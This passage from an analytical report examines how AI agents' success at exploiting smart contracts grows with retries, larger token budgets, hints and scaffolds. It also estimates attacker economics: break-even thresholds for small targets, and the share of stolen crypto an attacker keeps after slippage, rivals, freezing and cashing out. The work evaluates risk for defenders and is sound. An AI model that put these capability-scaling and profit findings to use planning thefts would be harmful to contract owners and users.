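If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.5, that is 75% for two runs and 99.9% for ten. The formula overestimates success when p is an average over many targets, as Gervais and Zhou's data show. Their best model, o3-pro, reproduced 18 of 36 thefts in its first run, so the formula predicts 27 after a second run, but the actual total was 23.

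| Result of o3-pro's two runs | Actual thefts | Expected if every theft had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 16 | 9 |
| One succeeded | 7 | 18 |
| Neither succeeded | 13 | 9 |

The second run succeeded on 16 of the 18 thefts that o3-pro had solved in the first, but on only five of the 18 it had failed. Targets vary in difficulty, and some may be impossible for a given model. If 12 of the thefts were impossible for o3-pro and it had a 75% chance on each of the other 24, one run would solve 18 on average and two runs together would solve 22.5, close to the actual 18 and 23. Ten runs would solve 24, whereas the formula with p = 0.5 predicts nearly all 36.

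But two failures don't prove that a target is impossible. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would usually fail twice, but it would succeed after 20 runs on average, which would cost about $72 at o3-pro's average price per run. A common rule of thumb puts the share of targets solved after k runs at exp(−a × k^(−b)), with a and b positive, which implies that a model eventually solves everything. Fitted to o3-pro's 18 thefts after one run and 23 after two, it predicts about 31 after ten runs instead of 24. Two runs per theft are too few to tell which prediction is better.

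Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use a method that avoids the averaging error. They run the agent n times on each task, count the successes c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. They average over tasks only after doing this for each one. A task with three successes in 12 runs scores 25% for one attempt and 62% for three, while a task with no successes scores zero for any number of attempts.

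Retries also require a target that the attacker can reset. A private copy of a blockchain is ideal, because failed scripts leave no trace and the attacker can see which ones make a profit. A company's login page may lock the account after a few failures, so Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one attempt at such systems.

An attacker who can retry can do better than simply starting again. Wei and colleagues had an agent read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before the next one, which worked better than plain retries. On 36 puzzles from a high-school hacking contest, their agent's success rate was 58% with one attempt, and they could raise it to above 81% for less than $36 of computing. Part of the gain comes from allowing several attempts, and the model was a small one from 2024, so the exact figure is a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

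If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker can practise elsewhere first. Wei and colleagues trained a model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it did better on puzzles it hadn't seen. Training it for longer made its attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of retries.

Newer models seem to gain less from repeated attempts. Xiao and colleagues found that extra runs on SCONE-bench added less revenue than they had a year earlier, which they attribute to models finding the best approach more efficiently. That makes sense, because retrying adds little when a model nearly always succeeds on the targets within its reach. More time on the other targets could still help considerably.

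### Longer runs

A1 succeeded more often when it could try more scripts in a run. Averaged over the six models, 7.4% of runs succeeded with their first script. A second script added 9.7 percentage points, and the third, fourth and fifth added 3.7, 5.1 and 2.8 points, bringing the total to 28.7%. The gains mostly shrank because the easier thefts succeeded early, but they hadn't reached zero by the five-script limit.

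Continuing a run also worked better than starting a new one. When o3-pro could try two scripts in the same run, it succeeded 37.5% of the time. With two separate runs of one script each, it solved 25% of the thefts. Continuing did at least as well for all six models, presumably because the agent could learn from the error message. At the average token counts and prices that Gervais and Zhou report, o3-pro's second script in a run cost about $0.86, compared with $1.08 for its first.

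Recent models can use far more than five turns. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, reported that newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's agents needed a limit of 50 million tokens, rather than 10 million, to solve about 8% of its tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

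*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked at the same kind of data for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Newer models solved harder puzzles, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens on the ones they solved. However, the agents were told whether each answer was correct. That would be a large advantage in many settings, but an attacker working on a copied blockchain gets much the same information by checking the profit.

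More compute doesn't always help. Nearly doubling the budget on software-engineering tasks added only 0.3 points, and on a medical benchmark every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

Whether a test detects an ability can depend on its token budget. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

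The token budget also affects the task length at which AISI estimates that the best models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in this estimate was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A larger budget clearly raises the estimate, but the 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI has warned that removing the 2.5-million-token limit makes success rates too high for such an estimate.

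### When a longer run pays

A logarithmic gain becomes expensive, because each equal step in success costs twice as much as the one before. Whether it pays depends on how much the attacker already knows. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with the 50-million-token limit. Suppose that doubling the limit adds $10 to the cost of a run and 3 percentage points to the chance of success. If the attacker knows that a contract has a flaw, the extra spending pays when the exploit would bring in more than

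$10 / 0.03 = $333

If only one contract in a thousand has a flaw, the attacker pays the extra $10 on all of them, and the threshold rises to about $333,000. Long runs therefore suit targets that are very rich or that a cheaper scan has already flagged. (The 3 points are an assumption, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a scan of live contracts.)

At some point the attacker should also stop a run and start another. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew. It then rose because the extra tokens went to runs in which the agent had already made a fatal mistake or was following a hopeless idea.

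*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds a similar turning point outside cybersecurity. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with up to 100 million tokens. At first, continuing a run improved the solution faster than starting new ones, but eventually new runs did better. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several shorter runs helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as programming. Hacking resembles those tasks, so the best time to start a new run may come late.

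### Knowledge and hints

Extra knowledge has produced some of the largest gains in exploit tests.

| Test | What the researchers added | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z crypto, 20 price-manipulation thefts | Notes distilled from the same 20 thefts | 10% | 70% |
| EVMbench, exploit task | Hints from people | 65.2% | 95.7% |
| *EvoPoC*, one theft, five runs | Selected knowledge about similar flaws | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

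a16z crypto's rise from two successes to 14 is too large to be luck, but the researchers had in effect taught to the test. They wrote the notes in general terms, yet every type of flaw in the benchmark appeared in them. They did this deliberately, to find out how well the agent could do with nearly complete guidance. The result is therefore closer to a ceiling for this kind of help than to a prediction for unfamiliar contracts. Even with this guidance, the agent still failed six times.

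The EVMbench figures, which Peng and colleagues quote from the benchmark's own paper, probably reflect help with finding flaws. If the hints only revealed the flaw, the figures imply that the agent could find it alone about 68% of the time (65.2 / 95.7) and almost always exploit it afterwards. In the a16z crypto test, the agent already found the flaws, so the notes must have helped it make money from them. Knowledge can therefore improve either finding or exploiting flaws, depending on which is limiting the agent.

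*EvoPoC* gives some evidence that the benefit carries over to new targets. In the example in the table, GPT-5 working without help recognised the flaw every time but never produced a working exploit. The researchers had chosen the added knowledge to suit that case. But in their main test, they built the knowledge graph without using the test cases, and the system reproduced 85 of 88 past thefts, although the models may have remembered some of them.

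Real attackers can sometimes get hints too, from published repairs or from past thefts of similar contracts. An insider may know even more. Someone who runs an oracle, for example, knows which checks it performs and which contracts rely on it, so a test that gives the agent only the code could underestimate what that person could do with the same model.

### Scaffolds and teams of agents

General changes to the scaffold have had smaller and less consistent effects. Peng and colleagues ran three models in the scaffolds made by each model's developer and in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. In five of six comparisons, the models detected a larger share of the flaws with OpenCode, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. Most configurations had only one trial, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

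Extra tools can also lower scores. Custom tools raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection score from 35.0% to 37.5%, but its exploit score fell from 32.0% to 20.8%. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on the exploit task at its lowest effort setting and 29.2% at its highest. The exploit task has only 24 flaws, so these drops in exploit score amount to two or three flaws. An attacker could also try several settings and keep the best result.

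The evidence on teams of agents is mixed. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that a team of GPT-4 agents exploited about twice as many website flaws as a single agent. Peng and colleagues found no such benefit with GPT-5.3-Codex. In multi-agent mode, the model detected 23.3% of EVMbench's flaws, averaged over four levels of reasoning effort, compared with 24.2% as a single agent. Newer models may be able to do the planning that GPT-4 needed a separate agent for. The tasks also differed, and specialist agents may help less with finding flaws in a code repository than with exploring and attacking a website.

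### What one test can establish

A model's score with one budget and one scaffold is a lower bound on what it can do. AISI makes this point about any test in which success is still rising at the budget limit. The model's real ability can be far higher, as the rise from two to 14 thefts shows. The score is a lower bound for real attacks only if the test gave the agent no help that an attacker would lack, so EVMbench's 95.7% is not a lower bound for an attacker without hints.

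The gains also overlap. A retry, a longer run and a useful note may each turn the same failed attempt into a success, so multiplying the separate improvements would overstate what an attacker could achieve by using them all.

The main problem for someone setting a bond is that the attacker's budget depends on the prize. Xiao and colleagues' scan cost $1.22 per contract, which was reasonable when a typical exploit was worth a couple of thousand dollars. Someone with a realistic chance of taking $1 million from one contract could sensibly spend $10,000 on it, enough for more than 8,000 runs at that price or about 1,000 of AISI's long ones. To estimate s(a,i) for such a contract, a designer should therefore test at several budgets, up to the amount the prize would justify. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the estimate is too low.

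## Do small and neglected targets become worth attacking?

Plenty of people use weak passwords and out-of-date software for years and never come to harm. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explains this by the cost of the attacker's time. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for each person. In both cases the reward from attacking N people is

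reward = N × Y × V

where Y is the share of attempts that succeed (the yield) and V is the average amount taken per victim.

One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each target, at the US minimum wage, could reach only 386 people for $2,800 of labour. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people, so to make up the difference the targeted attacker has to fool a larger share of targets, find richer victims, or both. In a study that Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones fooled 16%, a 4.5-fold improvement. Even with that improvement, each victim would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as the spammer's average victim.

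Targeted attackers need rich victims, and they need to be able to tell who is rich. Wealth is concentrated enough to suit them, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. They ignore nearly everyone else, however weak their defences. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft report, accepts that knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but argues that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

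This protection lasts only while the effort per victim is expensive. If it cost one cent instead of an hour's wage, $2,800 would cover 280,000 people. The spammer would then reach only 1,250 times as many people, and with the same 4.5-fold yield, a targeted attacker could match the spammer's return if each victim were worth about 280 times the spammer's average.

### Scale before skill

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this reasoning to language models. They start from a simple equation:

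value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Much of the cost of attacking a program is the same however many people use it. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. They have also treated all their victims alike, for example by encrypting everyone's files and demanding a ransom, because working out what each victim would pay most to protect took too much labour. The researchers argue that language models remove both constraints.

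To test the first part, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 extensions, which the researchers checked by hand. They confirmed 19, three of them with high-severity flaws. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per high-severity one.

Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were very unlikely to be profitable at the time. Companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of $501 for flaws of the type they found. If a flaw's value were proportional to the number of users, the same flaw in an extension with 1,000 users would be worth 50 cents at most. The $270 also leaves out the labour of checking the 54 reports, which the model couldn't do itself. But the experiment showed how neglected such software is. When the researchers wrote to the developers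 of the flawed extensions, only one replied and fixed the problem.

The second part used half a million emails from the energy company Enron as a stand-in for a victim's files. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, with just under 70% correct. The model cost $60 to $100 to run and the conventional tool $1.50, so the model was worth using only if a password would sell for more than about 40 cents. Finding secrets that someone might pay to keep quiet required a better model, which would have cost several thousand dollars to run on the whole collection.

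Carlini and colleagues expected models to become useful for attacking many easy targets before they became useful for attacks that require expert skill. In May 2025 models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, so they seemed unlikely to help a sophisticated group rob a bank. But an attacker with thousands of easy targets doesn't need expert skill. If 10% of the attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the revenue.

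The premise that models lag behind experts held for less than a year. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues, again including Nasr, reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, credits the model with the skills of an advanced security researcher. Anthropic was describing its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests also point to a large jump in skill.

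There is therefore little sign of a long period in which agents attacked small targets because they weren't good enough for large ones. Mythos Preview's results on major operating systems came only six months after the October 2025 scan of small tokens.

A more recent version of the argument assumes that agents have both scale and skill. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding flaws for a living, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that a "scarcity of elite attention" used to protect unglamorous software. The best people worked on browsers, which were valuable and prestigious, and ignored the routers, printers and databases that every regional bank and hospital runs. If agents make skilled attention abundant, attackers can aim at everything. Checking reports also takes less work now. Ptacek describes a system at Anthropic in which a second run of the model checks each report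 from the first, with a success rate of almost 100%. The neglected devices may also stay vulnerable for longer, since updating them can mean sending someone out to press a button.

This is a forecast by one experienced practitioner. None of the veteran researchers Ptacek consulted disagreed with its direction, but one thought layered defences would still make exploits difficult, and another doubted that agents could reproduce techniques that nobody has written down. Both objections apply mainly to well-defended software. A neglected printer has few layers of defence, and old techniques may be enough to break into it.

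### From $500,000 to $300

A simple example shows how much cheap examination changes. Suppose that examining a target costs $5,000 of skilled labour, and that one target in 100 turns out to be exploitable and yields everything it holds. The break-even value is

$5,000 / 0.01 = $500,000

If an agent does the same work with the same success rate for $3 of compute, it is

$3 / 0.01 = $300

Every target worth between $300 and $500,000 becomes worth examining. This assumes a generous rate of one flaw found per 100 targets. In the October scan, GPT-5 found a flaw in about one in 1,400 contracts, and at that rate the two thresholds would be about $4,300 and $7.1 million. The ratio between them stays the same because it depends only on the two costs.

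When the threshold falls by a factor of more than 1,600, the increase in attackers' earnings depends on how much money sits below the old threshold. Earnings don't necessarily rise by the same factor. The table compares two invented markets that each hold $1 billion, with the same costs and the same one-in-100 chance.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Large targets | 100 with $9 million each | 50 with $2 million each |
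| Small targets | 100,000 with $1,000 each | 90,000 with $10,000 each |
| Expected profit, human | $8.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Expected profit, agent | $9.7 million | $9.7 million |

The agent earns almost the same in both markets. In market A, that is only 14% more than the human earns, and part of the increase comes from saving labour on the large targets. In market B, it is 13 times what the human earns, because 90% of the money is in targets the human has no reason to examine.

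Real blockchains look more like market A, at least among the smallest targets. About 20,650 of the tokens that Xiao and colleagues considered for their scan had published source code and less than $1,000 of liquidity. Together, these tokens had at most $20.7 million of liquidity, about a sixth of what one thief took from Balancer. Liquidity excludes some kinds of value, such as accumulated fees, but the excluded value would have to be very large to change this conclusion.

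The $5,000 is also an assumption, and human attackers evidently had cheaper methods. The median theft in Huang and colleagues' collection of 541 since 2020 was $49,000, about a tenth of the example's threshold for human attackers. Some thieves probably used conventional scanning tools or reused a flaw they had found elsewhere, which would make each further target cheap. Small contracts were therefore never as safe as the example implies, and agents increase the risk to them less than the threshold's fall from $500,000 to $300 suggests.

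Herley's analysis gives another reason for caution. Attacks that anyone can automate attract competitors, which reduces what each attacker earns. A real attacker exploited the fee flaw from the October scan four days after the agents found it, so a slower thief would have got nothing.

### Old contracts and unpublished code

Large targets can be neglected too. Developers sometimes withhold a smart contract's source code to hide how their business works and perhaps to deter attackers. But Yang, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insecurity Through Obscurity* that the compiled program is still public on most blockchains. Anyone willing to work through it can look for flaws, and agents make that work cheaper.

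In June 2026 Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, attributed $36.7 million of losses to attacks on contracts with unpublished source code. It put the loss from a contract belonging to Truebit, a company that handles heavy computations for blockchain projects, at $26.2 million, or 71% of the total. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* lists the other three losses from the Chainalysis report: $5.9 million from Trusted Volumes, $3.2 million from Aperture Finance and $1.4 million from Ekubo.

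Truebit's developers had deployed the contract in 2021. Its flaw was an integer overflow, in which a number too large for the contract to store wraps around to a much smaller one. The attacker used this to create tokens for almost nothing and sell them back to the contract for ether. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that security firms traced 8,535 ether, worth $26.44 million. According to DL News, developers and auditors now check new contracts rigorously for this kind of error. Old contracts get those checks only if someone goes back to them, so an unchanged contract can become one of the weakest targets as it ages.

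The thief seems to have been looking for such contracts. Rekt's *Truebit*, an account of the theft, reports that the same wallet had drained a protocol called Sparkle 12 days earlier. Crowdfund Insider describes the earlier theft as smaller and as evidence of systematic scanning. Rekt also quotes the security researcher William Li, who observed that attackers were targeting old contracts more often. DL News reports that some developers attribute the trend to AI. Contracts from defunct projects are especially exposed, because money can remain in them after the people who might have noticed an attack have left.

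These cases don't show that small targets have become worth attacking. Even the smallest of the four losses, $1.4 million, is well above the $500,000 at which the human in the example would start looking. Truebit's contract held more than 50 times that threshold, and its balance was public. Perhaps specialists expected unpublished code to take much longer to read and rarely yield a profit. At $50,000 per examination and a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the break-even value would be $50 million, so leaving Truebit alone would have been sensible. Or they may have overlooked it. With cheap scans, neither the expense of examination nor an oversight would protect such a contract.

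A low-cost scan still has to be good enough to find the flaws. All but two of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested failed on the Truebit contract, which had the most valuable flaw in the group, so an attacker who used a weaker model to lower the cost per target might have missed it.

### Where most of the money is

Large targets will probably still account for most of the money stolen, since exploit revenue in Xiao and colleagues' data rose with the amount a contract held, not with the complexity of its code. Age didn't predict revenue either. Among the same 48 contracts from 2025, the correlation between a contract's age when attacked and the value of the exploit was 0.195, or −0.042 on logarithmic scales.

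The thefts in Huang and colleagues' collection also vary enormously in size. Their mean of $2.1 million implies a total of about $1.1 billion. The largest theft accounts for 45% of that total, while the smaller half of the thefts accounts for at most $13 million, or about 1%. Small thefts are less likely to enter such a collection, so their true share is probably higher, but a huge number would have to be missing for their total to rival that of the large ones.

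Recent thefts fit the same pattern. Thieves used a single software bug to take $320 million in bitcoin from the Liquid Network, according to Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026). That is almost nine times the $36.7 million lost from contracts with unpublished code. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls the theft from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, the largest in crypto history. That theft was about 174 times the losses from contracts with unpublished code.

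Obscure code can still expose a large target to attack. Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to send agents through any code that lies on the path to valuable assets, such as a forgotten login library or an old logging service. The incentive to attack that code then depends on the value of the assets behind it. A designer who estimates the profit from corruption should therefore include the parts of the system that nobody has looked at in years, because it is practical for an agent to examine all of them.

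Owners of small contracts can face a much greater risk even if the total stolen hardly changes. Suppose a contract holds $50,000 and has a one-in-100 chance of an exploitable flaw. If attackers only examine contracts holding at least $500,000, nobody looks at this one and any flaw does no harm. If that threshold falls to $300, someone probably will look, and the owner's expected loss rises from nothing to as much as $500. Across 10,000 such contracts, attackers could take about $5 million, which is small compared with the largest cryptocurrency thefts, but about 100 owners could lose everything in their contracts.

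## How much of an exploit's value can an attacker keep?

The formula for an attacker's profit includes k(a), the share of the proceeds that the attacker keeps. The invented example used a guess of 60% for both attackers. Tests with agents mostly don't measure this share, because they count simulated revenue at the moment the exploit ends. A real thief might never complete the exploit, or might lose the money later.

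A ledger helps to keep the losses apart:

amount kept = (sale proceeds − fees) × chance of being first × share not recovered × share left after cashing out

A simulation measures what the attacker would get from selling the stolen assets, which can be far below their quoted value. Legal risk further reduces what the exploit is worth to the attacker, but it is hard to put in dollars.

### From the quoted price to a sale

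In April 2026 an attacker exploited Hyperbridge, a bridge between blockchains, and created a billion tokens that were supposed to represent DOT, the currency of the Polkadot blockchain. At the quoted price of $1.22 each, they were worth $1.22 billion. The attacker sold them for about $237,000 (The Block, *Attacker exploits Polkadot-based Hyperbridge to mint 1 billion bridged DOT, nets $237K*, 2026), or about 2 cents for every $100 of quoted value.

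The main benchmarks avoid this mistake by counting only what the agent holds in the chain's own currency at the end. But the amount an attacker can keep still depends on the date. The rewards flaw that Xiao and colleagues' agents found was worth about $2,500 in October 2025, compared with nearly $19,000 at June's liquidity.

The sgETH case was more extreme because no exchange would swap the token for ether, so an estimate based on exchange liquidity would have valued the flaw at zero. Gervais and Zhou's agent redeemed the tokens with the issuer instead, so the limit was the amount of ether the issuer's contract could pay out. For an unusual token, a designer therefore has to check every way of redeeming it as well as every pool that trades it.

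### Capital and fees

Both benchmarks give the agent far more money than most thieves have. A1 starts with 100,000 units of the chain's currency and 10 million of each of two dollar-pegged tokens. At the ether price in the sgETH case, about $1,650, the ether alone would be worth $165 million. SCONE-bench gives the agent a million units, which would be worth $1.65 billion at the same price.

Gervais and Zhou chose these reserves so that the agent wouldn't need flash loans. An attacker who does need one has to pay a fee. If the fee is 0.1% (an assumption, since fees vary), borrowing $1 million costs $1,000, which is 0.5% of a $200,000 exploit but 40% of the $2,500 from the rewards flaw. The simulations therefore overstate profit most for exploits that need a lot of capital to take a little money.

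### Rivals and rescuers

On many blockchains, a transaction waits in public view before it takes effect. Anyone who sees that it will make money can try to submit a copy that sends the money to them instead, and offer a higher fee to go first. The original attacker can then raise their own fee. If the exploit yields $100,000, each gains from outbidding the other at any fee below that amount, so even the winner may keep very little. The rest goes to whoever decides the order of transactions.

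There seem to be no good published figures on how often rivals copy exploits. Gervais and Zhou consider a related race, in which an attacker and a defender scan the same contract with equally good tools, and assume that each wins half the time. With a cost of $3 per scan and one flawed contract in 1,000, the attacker's break-even value doubles from $3,000 to

2 × $3 / 0.001 = $6,000

The same assumption would turn the October scan's $218 profit into a loss of about $1,600.

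The two flaws from that scan suggest that people do race to reach the same flaw, though not always quickly. The thief used the fee flaw four days after the agents found it, and the white hat reached the rewards flaw while the researchers were still arranging a rescue with SEAL, a crypto security group. An attacker would probably have succeeded by using either flaw on the day of the scan, but would have got nothing by waiting.

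Waiting can also make an exploit more profitable, though, because liquidity changes. Waiting to exploit the rewards flaw until the pools returned to their June depth would have raised its value from $2,500 to $19,000. Even if that recovery had been certain, waiting would have been worthwhile only if there was at least a 13% chance that nobody else would use or fix the flaw first.

Defenders can also interrupt a theft partway through. In April 2026 attackers corrupted a service that Kelp DAO, a staking platform, relied on to verify messages between blockchains. Blockaid's *How a Single LayerZero DVN Compromise Drained $292M from KelpDAO* reports that they stole 116,500 tokens worth about $292 million. Kelp DAO's emergency controls then blocked an attempt to take another 40,000, worth about $100 million at the same price. Neither SCONE-bench nor A1 includes rivals or defenders who react like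 this.

### Freezing and recovery

Victims usually get little back. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) counted 224 hacks in the first half of 2026, with losses of $1.32 billion. Victims recovered something in 16 of them (7%) and got back 10.9% of the money. A year earlier, they recovered something in 5 of 119 hacks and got back 4.6%.

Other counts vary widely:

- Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026) reports a return rate of 0.8% across 60 attacks that took $1.18 billion.
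- Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) gives about 7% for 255 hacks in 2025.
- The *2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report* (2024), from the security firm CertiK, lists $99.3 million returned in the second quarter of 2024, which was about 14% of the money stolen.

At least some of these totals include phishing and stolen passwords or keys, so they are only a rough guide to exploits of faulty code. A few large cases can also change them a lot. After the Kelp DAO theft, for example, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, used emergency powers to put $71 million out of the attackers' reach. If Sypalo and Syrotin's 10.9% includes that money, this one case makes up about half of everything recovered in those six months.

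The average is also far from what happened in most hacks. In 93% of them, nobody recovered anything. In three others, the attackers agreed to return the money except for a "bounty" of about 10%.

The share of stolen money that victims get back can differ from the share that the attacker loses. Frozen money is useless to a thief even if it never reaches the victims, so return rates can understate the attacker's losses. Compensation can make return rates overstate those losses, because it repays victims without taking money from the thief. After a theft from Drift, a trading platform, the stablecoin issuer Tether committed $127.5 million to a recovery pool for users, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026).

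An attacker can lose the use of far more money than the victim recovers, as the October 2026 theft from Binance shows. The thieves took $6.3 billion by deceiving staff, not by exploiting a flawed contract. Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack* reports that two stablecoin issuers froze $2.7 billion soon afterwards. By 22 November the frozen total had reached $2.85 billion, about 45% of the stolen money, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Binance recovered its first $27.8 million, or 0.4%, in early December, as Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

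| Theft | Amount taken | Frozen or seized |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | $2.85 billion (45%) |
| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | $292 million | $71 million (24%) |
| Uranium, April 2021 (alleged) | $53.3 million | about $31 million, at February 2025 prices |

Courts and stablecoin issuers put far more effort into big thefts like these than into small ones, and they are unlikely to pursue a $2,500 theft.

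### Cashing out and going to prison

The crypto exchange Uranium is the most useful case for tracing stolen money because it is also in A1's test set. In *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a man it accuses of robbing Uranium twice in April 2021. He is presumed innocent.

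Prosecutors say the first theft took about $1.4 million. The thief returned most of it under an agreement that let him keep about $386,000, or 28%, as a supposed bug bounty. The second took $53.3 million from 26 exchange pools and put Uranium out of business. Almost four years later, in February 2025, investigators seized cryptocurrency worth about $31 million. That is 58% of the amount stolen, but the two figures use prices from different years, so the true share recovered could be quite different.

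The man also allegedly spent about $3.8 million on trading cards, a Roman coin and a piece of the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Investigators seized several collectibles from his home, so a thief can lose stolen money even after spending it. He surrendered in March 2026, nearly five years after the thefts, and faces up to 10 years in prison for computer fraud and up to 20 for money laundering.

Reliable figures for what thieves pay to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable money are hard to find, but the delays give some idea of the difficulty. In Sypalo and Syrotin's data, the average time between the announcement of a hack and the first identified attempt to launder the proceeds rose from 51 hours in early 2025 to 76 hours in early 2026. Global Ledger found that about half of the money stolen in 2025 remained unspent. Three weeks after the Binance theft, $2.35 billion was still in wallets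 linked to the attack. Excluding that and the frozen funds, the thieves had moved only about $1.1 billion, or 17% of the total. They may be holding some of the unspent money until attention fades, so not all of it is lost to them.

Legal risk differs from the other costs because a prison sentence doesn't shrink in proportion to the theft. If a thief would need $5 million to accept being convicted and puts the chance of conviction at 2%, the legal risk of each attempt is equivalent to losing $100,000, which is more than most small exploits bring in. A hacker working for a government that won't extradite them may consider that risk close to zero. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) attributes about 66% of the money stolen in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, so the threat of prosecution may do little to deter the hackers behind much of the theft. The share an attacker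 keeps therefore depends on their exposure to prosecution as well as their skill.

### A worked example

TRM Labs puts the median hack in the first half of 2026 at $219,000. Under the pool formula, an attacker who sold tokens quoted at $438,000 into a pool holding $438,000 worth of ether would receive $219,000, half the quoted value.

| Step | Assumption | Expected amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted value | | $438,000 |
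| Sale | Half lost to the falling price | $219,000 |
| Fees and capital | $1 million loan at 0.1% | $218,000 |
| Rivals and rescuers | 50% chance of being first | $109,000 |
| Freezing and recovery | 10.9% lost | $97,000 |
| Cashing out | 10% lost | $87,000 |

The attacker expects to keep about 20% of the quoted value, or 40% of the simulated value. If they win the race, they keep about 80% of the simulated value.

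The 10% for cashing out is a guess, and the 50% chance of being first is Gervais and Zhou's assumption. The next table therefore changes one step at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Step changed | Bad case for the attacker | Good case for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | $0 (the same discount as Hyperbridge) | $175,000 (the full quoted value) |
| Rivals and rescuers | $0 (someone else is first) | $175,000 (no competition) |
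| Freezing and recovery | $10,000 (keeps a 10% bounty) | $98,000 (nothing recovered) |
| Cashing out | $49,000 (half lost) | $97,000 (nothing lost) |

The sale is the largest correction to an exploit's quoted value and can remove more than 99.9% of it. Simulations already include the sale, so the largest correction to a simulated figure is probably competition, which also has the worst data. Recovery removes much less on average, although it can take nearly everything in a particular case.

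Legal risk could determine whether an attacker attempts this theft. If that risk is valued at $100,000 per attempt, the theft has a negative expected value, while a state-backed hacker who doesn't face the risk would still expect a profit of about $87,000.

### When simulations understate the profit

Simulations can also be wrong in the other direction. A1 stops at the first script that makes any money, and Gervais and Zhou warn that the real exposure could be larger than their figures. On Uranium, A1 took $8.6 million, while prosecutors put the real theft at $53.3 million, about six times as much. (The benchmark's own figure for the real theft is $40.8 million, which would still be almost five times as much.)

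An agent can also overlook where the profit is. In one of a16z crypto's cases, the agent kept concluding that there was nothing worth taking, because the only valuable asset it could reach was the one whose price it was manipulating. The real attacker profited from that same asset.

Some profits don't appear on the copied blockchain. After the Hyperbridge theft, the price of genuine DOT fell from about $1.22 to $1.18, even though the flaw didn't affect it. Someone who had bet against DOT could have profited, but neither benchmark would have counted that gain.

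The two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out. Even if the real attackers kept only 40% of the $51.4 million they took in the 17 VERITE thefts that A1 reproduced, they would have ended up with about $20.6 million, more than twice A1's simulated $9.2 million. Multiplying A1's total by 40% to allow for real-world losses would give $3.7 million, less than a fifth of the attackers' $20.6 million. A designer should therefore check how hard an agent tried to maximise its revenue before discounting it.

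## What do bug bounties and zero-day prices tell us?

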